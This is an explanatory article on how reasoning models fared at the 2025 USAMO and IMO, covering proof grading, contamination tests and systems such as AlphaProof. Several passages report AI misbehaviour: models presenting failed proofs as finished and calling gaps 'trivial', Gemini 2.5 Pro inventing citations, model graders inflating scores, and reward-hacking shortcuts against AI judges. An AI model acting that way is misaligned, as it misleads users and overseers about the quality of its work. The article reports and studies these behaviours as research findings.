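# Reasoning models at fresh mathematics olympiads, from USAMO 2025 to IMO 2025 gold

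## Olympiad proofs and reasoning models before March 2025

In March 2025, expert graders marked proofs by leading public AI models for the newly released problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the models earned less than 5% of the points. Four months later, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), that year's cutoff for a gold medal.

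All of these systems were reasoning models, language models that developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of working before they answer. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, with a score for each attempt guiding the next adjustment. By early 2025, such models matched strong human contestants in competitions with numerical answers. The usual training was poorly suited to olympiad problems, however, because their solutions are proofs.

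### The contests and their scoring

The IMO is an annual contest that began in 1959. Each country sends up to six pre-university students, who work alone on three problems in 4.5 hours on each of two days. The six problems, P1 to P6, come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to a preview of the 2025 contest by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, each day usually has one easy, one medium and one hard problem, so P3 and P6 tend to be the hardest. The USAMO, which helps to select the American team, has the same format, though its P3 and P6 are sometimes a little easier.

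Graders give each solution 0 to 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and they are sparing with partial credit. What they mark is the argument, even when a problem has a definite answer. P5 of the 2025 USAMO, for example, concerns the fraction

$$\frac{\binom{n}{0}^{k}+\binom{n}{1}^{k}+\cdots+\binom{n}{n}^{k}}{n+1}$$

Contestants had to find which positive whole-number exponents *k* make the expression a whole number for every positive whole number *n*. Setting *n* = 2 gives (2 + 2^*k*)/3, which is a whole number only if *k* is even, so one line of work rules out every odd *k*. A student might well then guess that the answer is "all even *k*". Proving that every even *k* works for every *n* is the hard part. At the IMO, a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 of the 7 points.

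### Why the gold cutoff moves

The IMO has no fixed score for a medal. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) describes how the Jury, made up mainly of the national team leaders, sets the boundaries. The Jury ranks contestants by total score and gives medals to at most half of them, unless two thirds of its members agree to exceed that limit. Gold, silver and bronze medals must be roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. If half the contestants won medals in exactly that ratio, one in twelve would win gold. The actual share varies because the Jury does not separate contestants with equal totals. Gold went to 58 of 609 contestants in 2024, 72 of 630 in 2025 and 55 of 666 in 2026. Since 2015, the Jury has voted on charts of medal numbers without seeing the corresponding scores, which makes it harder for leaders to vote for boundaries that suit their own teams.

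The gold cutoff depends on how well that year's contestants do on that year's problems. By Epoch AI's count, four complete solutions (28 points) were enough for gold in three of the ten years before the 2025 contest, and the other seven years required five. A model could therefore win gold one year and silver the next with no change in ability.

A deeper problem with using medals to measure machines is that people and programs find different problems hard. If the problems that defeat most students can be solved by long mechanical calculation, the human cutoff falls while the machine's score rises. Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for this reason. Its preview gave AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's specialized theorem prover, a 70% chance of gold in 2025, provided the company released a result, and only a 5% chance of showing impressive creativity.

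The common measure of a single problem's difficulty is the MOHS rating, which the olympiad coach Evan Chen devised. *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) defines the scale in steps of 5, from 0 to a practical maximum of 50. A 5 is a very easy opening problem, a 25 fits comfortably in the middle slot, a 40 is too hard for that slot, and a 50 is a problem that fewer than about five contestants solve. Chen rated the IMO 2024 problems, from P1 to P6, at 5, 25, 45, 10, 35 and 40.

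Chen's ratings do not always follow the contest statistics. He gave both P2 and P3 of IMO 2017 a 40, although contestants averaged 2.3 points on P2 and 0.04 on P3. He says that the grading scheme for P2 was far too generous, and that P2 took so much time that few students had any left for P3.

The scale remains Chen's personal opinion. In *MOHS was a mistake*, a 2024 post on his blog under the name vEnhance, he advised stronger students to stop using it because arguments about difficulty had become arguments about who was clever. The scale also transfers imperfectly to machines, because Chen counts laborious detail as difficulty, which a program can handle easily. He also rates problems on the assumption that students don't know a specialized theorem that would make them trivial, but a language model may well have been trained on it.

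### Training on answers that a program can check

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and published its training method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest version, R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. During training, the model writes 16 attempts at each question and must put each final answer in a set place, such as a box. A program scores the attempt 1 if that answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, and nobody grades the working. This score is a verifiable reward, which means a training signal that a program can compute.

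The training algorithm then compares the attempts with one another. Leaving aside a second reward for keeping to the required layout, attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 fail, the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs problems the model can already solve sometimes.

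The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the qualifying rounds for the USAMO, suits this training well because every answer is a whole number. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, and it developed habits the researchers had not taught it, such as rechecking a step or trying another approach.

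DeepSeek's training set of about 26,000 mathematics questions excluded proofs, which have no final answer to match, because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same company, points out that even when a question has a final answer, a model rewarded for matching it can reach the right number through flawed logic or lucky errors and still receive full reward. The paper reports that models trained this way often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs as sound.

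Guo and colleagues decided against using a second model to grade proofs and other reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, a model tends to find shortcuts that raise the judge's score without improving the work. As a result, a model might learn to write proofs only as a side effect of its training. The USAMO solutions that Petrov and colleagues collected show signs of this training, as many models boxed a final answer even for problems that didn't call for one. On the P5 quoted above, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers qualify, but then boxed only the number 2.

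### Spending more computation on each problem

Developers can also raise a score after training by using more computation while the model works on a problem (test-time compute), through longer reasoning or more attempts. This is easy to do on the AIME. When Guo and colleagues had R1-Zero answer each question several times and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%.

Voting does not work for proofs, because two sound proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common. A person or a model has to judge them. A scaffold is a program around the model that makes it produce, check, compare or revise several attempts. The simplest kind, best-of-*n*, generates *n* attempts and submits the one it judges best. Shao and colleagues built a much more elaborate scaffold for their hardest problems. Their model writes 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times, for a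 total of 4,096 reviews before any revision. The scaffold keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with 8 reviews, preferring reviews that found a fault. The model then writes a revised proof from each proof-review pair. The cycle repeats up to 16 times, or until a proof passes all 64 of its reviews.

A scaffold like this and a single attempt by the same model produce scores that measure different things, and their costs per problem can differ by a factor of thousands.

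### AlphaProof and the silver-medal score of 2024

Google DeepMind had already worked around the missing reward by using formal proofs. These are written in a language such as Lean, where a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. A program can therefore check a formal proof as reliably as an AIME answer.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built AlphaProof on this idea. A language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. AlphaProof combined a neural network, which proposed the next proof step, with a search through possible sequences of steps. It trained on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted.

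When search failed to solve a problem, AlphaProof trained further on variants of it. A language model generated hundreds of thousands of these, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof trained on them until it solved the original. Large gains required far more computation. Hubert and colleagues tested the system on 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry. It solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one TPU (Google's AI chip), 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours per problem, and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days per problem, which is 360,000 times the smallest budget.

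In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's IMO. It had frozen the program's main training before the problems came out, so that training could not have included them. Lean's library was poorly equipped for olympiad geometry, so a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the one geometry problem. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi et al., 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 84% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 54% for its predecessor.

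Human experts translated the other five problems into Lean. For each problem that required an answer as well as a proof, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied 500 guesses, and AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong ones. It eliminated 99% of them for P1 and 98% for P2, but only 7% for P6. It then proved P1, P2 and P6, taking two to three days on each. AlphaGeometry 2 solved P4 within 19 seconds of receiving the translated problem. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by IMO rules and gave all four full points. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) put the total at 28 points, one short of gold. A score of 28 would have earned gold in three of the ten years that Epoch AI counted.

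The human help with translation probably matters less to this result than it seems to. In a side experiment, Google DeepMind's automatic translator also produced correct Lean versions of P1, P2 and P6, the problems AlphaProof solved. The extra days AlphaProof took do rule out a direct comparison with students, who get nine hours for the whole exam. Epoch AI gave the extra time little weight, arguing that engineers can usually speed up a method once it works.

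AlphaProof failed on P3 and P5, both combinatorics problems. P5 was so awkward to state in Lean that the experts' first attempts failed. Chen rated its difficulty at 35, below the 40 he gave P6, which AlphaProof solved but only five contestants did. Epoch AI's explanation is that P6 could be solved by brute force. The problem concerns a function with a given property, and AlphaProof applied that property repeatedly in a long case-by-case argument that resembles none of the seven solutions in the organizers' guide. This approach wouldn't work on P3 and P5, because a solver first had to see some underlying structure.

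Gowers was more impressed, and singled out the program's ability to find "a non-obvious construction". One contest is too little evidence to judge how much insight went into the proofs, but on the larger set of past IMO problems, AlphaProof was much weaker in combinatorics than in number theory or algebra. At its highest compute budget, it solved 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra.

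Google DeepMind also tested a Gemini-based system on the 2024 problems without translating them into a formal language. The company reported "great promise" but gave no score. Its official entry a year later also worked in ordinary language. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe a model that read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs within the 4.5-hour sessions.

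## Why newly set contest problems make a cleaner test

Google DeepMind could be sure that AlphaProof's main training had not included the 2024 problems. Outside researchers testing a company's model can rarely be that sure. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) points out that developers of recent models do not fully disclose their training data, which may already contain widely circulated tests. A model whose training data is contaminated with test problems or their solutions may recall an answer instead of working it out.

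The AIME is especially vulnerable to memorization because its answers run only from 0 to 999, so a model needs to retain only three digits to get a problem right from memory. Old papers are also easy to find in a convenient form. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2024*, part of an open collection of AI tests, includes an answer and a step-by-step solution with each problem. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) also counts a less direct form of contamination. A developer who never trains on the problems may still use scores on them to choose between versions of a model, and so favor the one that happens to suit that exam.

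A simplified calculation shows why a high mark on an old contest is hard to interpret. Suppose a model can work out a share *s* of the problems and remembers the answers to a share *m*, with no link between the two. Its expected score is

$$s + m(1-s)$$

A model that can solve half the problems and has memorized 30% of the answers scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 65%. A model that can solve 65% of the problems and has memorized none of the answers gets the same score. On problems that neither model has seen, the first model's score drops to 50% and the second's stays at 65%.

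### How MathArena tests models

MathArena, a project described by Balunovic and colleagues, tests models on exams that did not exist when the models were trained. Its researchers work at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute in Sofia, and several of them also wrote *Proof or Bluff?*.

MathArena uses contests that recur, mostly once a year, because the organizers supply new problems each time and vet them for originality. The latest version of the paper covers seven contests, 162 problems and more than 50 models. The AIME and three university tournaments provide 130 problems with final answers, and the USAMO and IMO provide 12 proof problems. The other 20 come from Project Euler, a website whose problems usually require writing code.

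When a contest takes place, the researchers copy the problems from the official source, check them for errors and run the models as close to the contest date as they can. They use each developer's recommended settings and do no tuning of their own. They run each model four times on every problem and average the scores, because a model may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next.

For final answers, a program compares the model's result with the official one. A second AI model does the same, and a person inspects any disagreement. These checks would be excessive on a test with thousands of questions, but on a 30-problem exam, a program that consistently misread one correct answer would lower a model's score by 3.3 percentage points. Proofs need human judges, and two grade each solution without knowing which model wrote it.

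The researchers then publish the scores with nearly all the models' responses, so that anyone can check the marking. Their leaderboard flags every model released after the contest, because its training data could include the problems.

Some other tests, such as FrontierMath, avoid contamination by keeping their problems private. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't verify the results, and that the owners may give only some companies access. A newly released public contest avoids both difficulties, but its problems stop being new almost at once.

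### The evidence from AIME 2024

To look for contamination, Balunovic and colleagues compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Because one year's exam may be easier than the other's, they used the human contestants as a baseline. For example, if students at a given rank scored 65% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, a model that scored 60% in 2025 should have scored about 65% in 2024. Repeating this for every rank gives a line of expected scores, and a model well above the line did better on the 2024 exam than the change in difficulty can explain.

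Most models were above it, by 10% to 20%. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that HMMT is less prominent and so less likely to appear in training sets.

The most extreme case was QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba's Qwen team. It was released on November 27, 2024 (Willison, 2024), after the 2024 AIME and about ten weeks before the 2025 exam. Qwen reported a score of 50.0% on the AIME at release, but the model averaged 33.3% over four runs on the 2025 exam. On a 30-problem exam, that is the difference between 15 correct answers and 10. Balunovic and colleagues reported that the model exceeded the human line by nearly 60%. This fits Qwen's own figure better as a relative difference, since 60% more than 33.3% is about 53%, while 60 percentage points more would be 93%.

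That gap is suggestive, but for a single model it could be chance. The raw gap is 16.7 percentage points, and with 30 problems in each exam, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 12.5 points. The pattern across many models is better evidence, but their results aren't independent, because they all took the same two exams. If the 2024 problems rewarded patient calculation more than the 2025 ones did, every model would rise above the human line.

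A comparison without a human baseline is even easier to misread. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on the 2025 exam. Most of the drop came from the model failing to finish its reasoning. It finished 62.0% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones, and its answers to the new problems it finished were all correct.

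The unfinished attempts did show signs of memory, since the model still gave the right answer to 6.6% of the old problems and none of the new ones. Even if all of those answers came from recall, they add only about 2.5 points (0.38 × 6.6%) to the old score, out of a gap of nearly 22. Recall could account for more of the gap, since a model may also finish sooner on a problem it has partly memorized.

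Hiding part of the question is a more direct test for recall. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over 16 attempts, scored 18.3% on AIME 2024 with the full text of each problem and 14.2% with only the first 40%. A solver that has not seen what a question asks should almost never answer it correctly, so the second score is hard to explain without memory. The effect depends on the test conditions, however, since the same model's score fell from 10% to zero under a different setup.

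Contamination seems to have inflated the models' AIME scores, but it does not seem to be the source of their ability. Lemmata's *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), a blog post from the week after the first of that year's two exams, found that the leading models did about as well as they had on the 2024 exam. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was already public, later averaged 86.7% across both 2025 exams at its high setting, a score it could not have reached just by memorizing old answers.

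### What a new problem can still give away

New problems may resemble old ones. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. It found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems.

The opening AIME problem asks for the sum of all bases *b* above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base *b*, these numerals equal *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7, and someone had already asked on Quora when the first divides the second. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, this happens exactly when *b* + 7 divides 56. The only bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49, so the answer is 70.

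Six of the eight AIME matches were among the first seven questions of their exams, which get harder as they go on, and a strong model hardly needs help with such early questions. Balunovic and colleagues concluded that the matches did not affect the overall results. A match on an early question could matter far more in a contest with six problems.

Olympiad problems can also draw on published research. P3 of the 2025 USAMO is related to Gabriel graphs, in which a line joins two points whenever the circle with that line as its diameter contains no other point. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) reports that models recognized this in their attempts but still did not solve the problem. The organizers probably did not expect any student to recognize the connection.

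If a result from a specialist journal supplies the key idea, a model that knows the result can write a correct proof without coming up with the idea, while a student has to invent it during the exam. This weakens the comparison with students, though it isn't cheating or contamination in the usual sense, because the problem itself is new. The contest date can't rule this out, so someone has to read the solutions to check.

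Whether a problem is fresh also depends on the model being tested. *Seirênes* (2026) gives an example from Alibaba's Qwen family. The 2025 AIME took place in February 2025, so it is a clean test for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, released in September 2024, but not for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, released in August 2025. The same caution applies to GPT-5, which leads the averages in MathArena's table and scored 95.0% on the 2025 AIME, because OpenAI released it six months after the exam. Its training data could have included the problems, though the release date doesn't show that it did.

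A contest can also become easy for models even when its problems are new. By May 2026, when MathArena's follow-up paper *Beyond Benchmarks* appeared, GPT-5.5 had reached 97% on that year's AIME and HMMT problems. The project was still actively maintaining only one of its original seven contests, Project Euler.

### How much six problems can measure

One more complete solution on the USAMO or IMO adds

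$$\frac{7}{42} \approx 16.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

to a single-attempt score, compared with 3.3 points for one more answer on the 30-problem AIME. With one problem fewer, the OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems would have missed gold at the 2025 IMO.

Luck alone can produce differences much larger than this. A system with an even chance of solving each of the six problems, and no partial credit, would score at least 35 points about 11% of the time and at most 7 points equally often. Of the 64 equally likely patterns of success and failure, 7 contain five or more solutions and another 7 contain at most one.

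Running a model four times reduces some of this noise. In MathArena's scoring, solving a problem on one extra run out of four adds 1.75 points to the average total, or about 4 percentage points. But repeated runs can't show how the model would have done on six different problems. Balunovic and colleagues estimate the variance of a score as

$$\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}$$

where *p̂* is the model's accuracy and *N* is the number of questions. Their published margin for QwQ-32B-Preview on the AIME, 33.3% ± 8.4, corresponds to *N* = 120, which counts all four attempts at each of the 30 problems as separate questions. With *N* = 30, the margin would be about ±17. The narrower range is reasonable for asking how the model would do if it took the same exam again. For predicting its score on another exam of the same kind, it is too narrow, because a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail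 it again.

Balunovic and colleagues defend small contests by pointing out that people use them to rank students. Results from the larger of these contests support that defense, since the AIME, HMMT and a Stanford tournament rank the models in almost the same order, with rank correlations above 97% (100% would mean identical rankings).

Six proof problems, however, are often too few to show which of two models is better. To test a lead, MathArena's researchers randomly swap the two models' results on individual questions and count how often chance produces a lead at least as large. In a simple version with one result per problem, suppose model A solves two problems that model B misses and they tie on the other four. Random swaps give A both of those problems a quarter of the time, so the lead is weak evidence. A would have to win five problems before the chance fell below 5%, to 1 in 32.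 Even with four runs per problem, the seven lowest of the ten models in MathArena's USAMO table were statistically indistinguishable. *Beyond Benchmarks* therefore treats proof contests as a way to follow the field's progress rather than a reliable way to compare models.

Luck of this kind can't explain a rise as large as the one in 2025. A system with a 5% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five out of six in fewer than one in 500,000 contests. A change in problem difficulty is a more serious possibility, because repeating the runs would not reveal it.

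Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) shows how uneven the difficulty of that year's problems was. Five of the six had MOHS difficulty ratings of 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth was rated 50. A hypothetical system that solved every problem rated up to 25 and none above would have scored 21 points on the 2024 IMO, where three problems had ratings that low, and missed gold by eight points. On the 2025 IMO, it would have scored 35 and won gold.

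## Graded proofs on the USAMO, March to June 2025

The 2025 USAMO took place on March 19 and 20. Within hours of the problems' release, Petrov and colleagues gave them to six public reasoning models, and experienced olympiad contestants then graded the proofs. Researchers had graded proofs by language models before, but on problems that could have been in the training data.

Checking only final answers would have missed a good deal of faulty reasoning. On the first 2025 AIME exam, a month earlier, OpenAI's o1 once gave the correct answer to Problem 14 after reasoning that Lemmata found completely wrong. The attempt counted as a success, but it would have earned almost no points under olympiad marking.

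### How the judges awarded points

The prompt told each model that human judges would grade its answer and that it should include every step of the proof, not just state the result. It did not ask for a boxed answer. Each model attempted each problem four times. OpenAI's models ran at their highest reasoning setting, and most of the others had a limit of 64,000 tokens (word fragments). The researchers removed the models' names and private reasoning from the solutions and converted them to PDF, so the judges saw only finished proofs.

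Each of the four judges had been on a national IMO team or had reached the last stage of selection for one. They practiced marking on three problems from the 2024 USAMO and cleared up some small misunderstandings. Each then marked three of the 2025 problems, so every solution received two independent marks. The USAMO publishes no official solutions or grading schemes, so the team wrote its own. It drew on solutions from community sites such as the Art of Problem Solving forums, after the judges verified them.

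The scheme for P1 shows how a solution earned points. The problem fixes two positive whole numbers, *k* and *d*. Contestants had to prove that once *n* is a large enough odd number, every digit of *n*^*k* in base 2*n* is greater than *d*. For example, 11³ = 1331, and in base 22 its digits are 2, 16 and 11, because 2 × 484 + 16 × 22 + 11 = 1331. The seven points were split 1-3-2-1:

- One point for a formula for each digit. Counting from the right and starting at *i* = 0, the digit is

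$$a_i = \left\lfloor \frac{n^k}{(2n)^i} \right\rfloor \bmod 2n$$

- Three points for rewriting the formula so that the remainder comes first and the rounding down comes last:

$$a_i = \left\lfloor \frac{n^k \bmod (2n)^{i+1}}{(2n)^i} \right\rfloor$$

- Two points for a lower bound. Both *n*^*k* and (2*n*)^(*i*+1) are multiples of *n*^(*i*+1), so the remainder is too. It can't be zero, because *n*^*k* is odd and (2*n*)^(*i*+1) is even. The remainder is therefore at least *n*^(*i*+1), and the digit is at least *n*/2^*i*, rounded down.
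- One point for choosing a large enough *n*, which requires a proof that *n*^*k* has at most *k* digits.

Since *i* never exceeds *k* − 1, it is enough that *n* ≥ (*d* + 1) · 2^(*k*−1), the bound in Chen's *USAMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025). For *k* = 3 and *d* = 1 this means *n* ≥ 8, and the digits of 11³ in base 22 all exceed 1.

A solution that was complete except for assuming the number of digits without proof would get 6 points. One that stated the digit formula and called the rest obvious would get 1. When a proof took a different approach from the grading scheme, the judges gave points for the progress they thought deserved them.

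### The scores, and which of them were blind

The six models in the first round averaged 1.4 points out of 42. The researchers added five more models over the following weeks, but the judges did not grade their proofs fully blind. Four of the five also came out after the exam. The fifth, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February.

| Model | Released after the exam | Graded blind | P1 | P4 | Total (of 42) | Cost of all 24 attempts |
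|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 28 version | yes | not fully | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | not fully | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | $6.23 |
| o3 | yes | not fully | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 | $24.17 |
| o4-mini | yes | not fully | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 | $2.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | yes | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | $2.03 |
| Grok 3 | no | not fully | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | free |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | yes | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | free |
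| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | yes | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | $9.03 |
| QwQ-32B | no | yes | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | $0.42 |
| o1-pro | no | yes | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | $228.15 |
| o3-mini | no | yes | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | $1.11 |

The seven lower-scoring models produced 168 solutions, and only one, by Grok 3 on P1, got full marks. The top four models got nearly all their points from P1 and P4, the two easiest problems, and none scored on P2. Scores had little to do with cost. OpenAI's o1-pro cost about 250 times as much to run as the May version of DeepSeek-R1 and earned a tenth as many points.

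Petrov and colleagues revised their abstract as these results came in. In the first version, of March 27, they reported that all the models had struggled, averaging less than 5%. By the fourth version, of April 30, they reported 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and less than 5% for every other model. The second figure no longer held once the judges had marked o3 and o4-mini, at about 22% and 19%. For a workshop that summer, they wrote that no model exceeded 30% and that most were below 5%. They also softened their conclusion, from calling current models "inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning tasks" in the early abstracts to writing of the models' limitations in the workshop version.

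The latest text of the paper wrongly describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as available before the problems became public. The full name of the tested version ends in "03-25", a date five days after the exam. Google can hardly have trained a model on the problems and their solutions in that time, so the result is still a fair test of ability on new problems. Google had also very probably done most of the training for a model capable of about 25% before anyone sat the exam. The figure of under 5% describes the models the public could use that week, which were already behind what at least one company had built.

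Contamination is a more serious possibility for the May version of DeepSeek-R1, since solutions had been online for two months when it came out. It got full marks on all four attempts at P1, but it scored zero on P2, P3 and P5, whose solutions were just as easy to find, so it had not simply memorized the exam. Lenient marking probably doesn't explain the higher scores, since the judges could also have known which solutions were Grok 3's, and they gave it 2.0.

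A statistical test on the ranking separated the top four models from the rest, except that it could not rule out Grok 3 being as good as o4-mini. The order within each group means little.

### Where the proofs went wrong

For each failed solution, the judges recorded the first point where the reasoning was wrong or insufficiently explained. They sorted these faults into four types: logic, unproven or false assumptions, creativity (a fundamentally wrong approach), and algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common.

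The paper's example of a logical error comes from P2, which concerns a polynomial *P* of degree *n* with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. Contestants had to prove that *P* has a nonreal root if, for some *k* smaller than *n*, every polynomial of degree *k* that divides *P* has at least one zero coefficient.

A proof can start by supposing that all the roots are real and keeping only *k* + 1 of them. Leaving out each of these roots in turn gives *k* + 1 divisors of degree *k*, each with a zero coefficient somewhere. The zero can't be the first or last coefficient, which leaves *k* − 1 positions, so two of the divisors must have a zero in the same position. Comparing those two shows that the polynomial with both roots left out has two neighboring coefficients equal to zero. A standard calculus argument shows that this is impossible for a polynomial whose roots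 are all real, distinct and nonzero.

On P2, Claude 3.7 compared two divisors that differed in a single root and correctly worked out what follows if both have a zero coefficient in the same position. This is a step in the real proof. It then concluded, by "continuing this logic", that all the coefficients would be zero, although it had dealt with only one position. Claude averaged 0.5 on the problem, the highest score of the eleven models.

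In P4, a geometry problem, a circle cuts the line through *B* and *C* at two points, *X* and *Y*, and the task is to prove that *C* is the midpoint of *XY*. One of o3-mini's attempts failed because it assumed without proof that *C* lies outside the circle. The midpoint of a chord always lies inside the circle, so the assumption contradicts the conclusion.

P3 was the example of a failure of creativity. Alice chooses a rule for building roads between cities, and Bob then places infinitely many cities. Alice wins if the roads connect all the cities without crossing. Most of the models argued that Bob wins, but Alice does. Her winning rule produces the Gabriel graph, which Epoch AI found in several models' attempts, so those models had named the right object but still argued for the wrong answer.

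Arithmetic was mostly a strength, but DeepSeek-R1 made more slips than the others. On P5, which asks when a sum of powers of binomial coefficients is divisible by *n* + 1, it tested *k* = 4 and *n* = 7. The correct sum is

$$2\,(1^4 + 7^4 + 21^4 + 35^4) = 3{,}395{,}016$$

which is divisible by 8. DeepSeek-R1 got 1,894,391 and concluded that *k* = 4 fails. Every term in the sum appears twice, so an odd total should have been a warning. The May version made no critical calculation errors at all.

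Each model also tended to repeat the same wrong strategy across its four attempts at a problem, which limits what extra attempts can achieve. Flash Thinking was the exception, but it switched approaches too much. In one attempt at P6, a problem about sharing out cupcakes, it alternated between network flows and a theorem about matchings, then wrote that "further investigation is needed". It ended with "The final answer is Yes", although the problem asked for a proof and contained no yes-or-no question.

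Nine of the 44 attempts at P4 were correct, and all nine used coordinates and algebra. The calculation is not long. Put *A* at (0, *a*), *B* at (−*b*, 0) and *C* at (*c*, 0). The circle passes through *A*, through a point *F* on *AB*, and through a point *P* that works out to be (0, −*bc*/*a*). *C* is the midpoint of *XY* exactly when the center of the circle lies directly above or below *C*. The whole problem then reduces to checking that the point

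$$\left(c,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a - \tfrac{bc}{a}\right)\right)$$

is as far from *F* as it is from *A*. Petrov and colleagues found this reliance on calculation worrying, because it rarely scales to harder problems and reveals little about the geometry. It is a valid proof all the same, and it received full marks.

### Habits that may come from training

Petrov and colleagues attributed some of the models' odd behavior to training on problems with short final answers. The clearest evidence is QwQ's response to P5, which boxed only the number 2, with the explanation that "the problem requires a boxed answer" and "the minimal solution is typically expected". Neither the problem nor the prompt included an instruction to box the answer, and QwQ wrote in the same passage that 2 was not strictly the full answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro once put an entire proof of P1 inside a box.

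Many models also checked a few small cases and then asserted the general result. In an attempt at P2, Flash Thinking picked the polynomial with roots 1, 2, …, *n*. When all the roots are positive, the coefficients alternate in sign and none is zero, so the claim holds for this polynomial. The model then wrote that it had proved the claim for every polynomial. But with a negative root, a coefficient can be zero, as in (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1) = *x*² − 1, which has no *x* term. Guessing from a pattern is reasonable when only the final number counts, so training that rewards only final answers may have encouraged the habit, though nobody tested this by training a model differently.

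Gemini 2.5 Pro's weakness was inventing references. All four of its attempts at P6 cited works that the judges could not find, including a paper on fair partitioning with an emoji in its title. In that problem, each of *n* people can divide a circle of cupcakes into *n* consecutive groups, each worth at least 1 to that person. The model had to prove that the cupcakes can be shared so that everyone gets at least 1. The lemma it attributed to the nonexistent paper drops the condition that the groups be consecutive, so it is stronger than the statement the model had to prove. Petrov and colleagues suspect that this happens because the model was trained with internet access and makes up a source when it can't search for one, but they offer no experiment to support this.

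The models' habit of presenting failed proofs as finished ones attracted the most attention, since human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. The models did this almost always. The only notable exceptions in the USAMO test were two attempts at P2 in which o3 conceded that it could not produce a rigorous solution. o3-mini often called an essential step "trivial" and moved on, which concealed the gap. Lemmata had noticed something similar in o3-mini's wrong AIME solutions, which tended to describe the doubtful step as "miraculous".

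### Language models as graders

Grading by hand is slow, so Petrov and colleagues tried to automate it. They gave o4-mini, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 the grading scheme for each problem, a verified solution and an example of a graded solution, and had the models grade the same proofs that the human judges graded.

Two of the three model graders, o3-mini and Claude, gave far too many points. The human judges' totals for the eleven models ran from 0.9 to 12.6, while o3-mini's ran from 10.5 to 23.8 and Claude's from 9.1 to 23.3. The inflation was worst when o3-mini graded its own proofs, which it gave 19.5 points, about 22 times the judges' 0.9. o3-mini also ranked the models incorrectly, placing QwQ first and the May version of DeepSeek-R1, which the judges had scored highest, ninth. Petrov and colleagues suggest that QwQ benefited because its simpler solutions were easier for a model to follow.

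The third grader, o4-mini, came much closer to the judges' scores. It gave the May DeepSeek-R1 12.0 points against the judges' 12.6, and Claude 2.0 against 1.5. But it gave o1-pro 12.8 against 1.2, and o3-mini 11.1 against 0.9. OpenAI developed both of those models and o4-mini.

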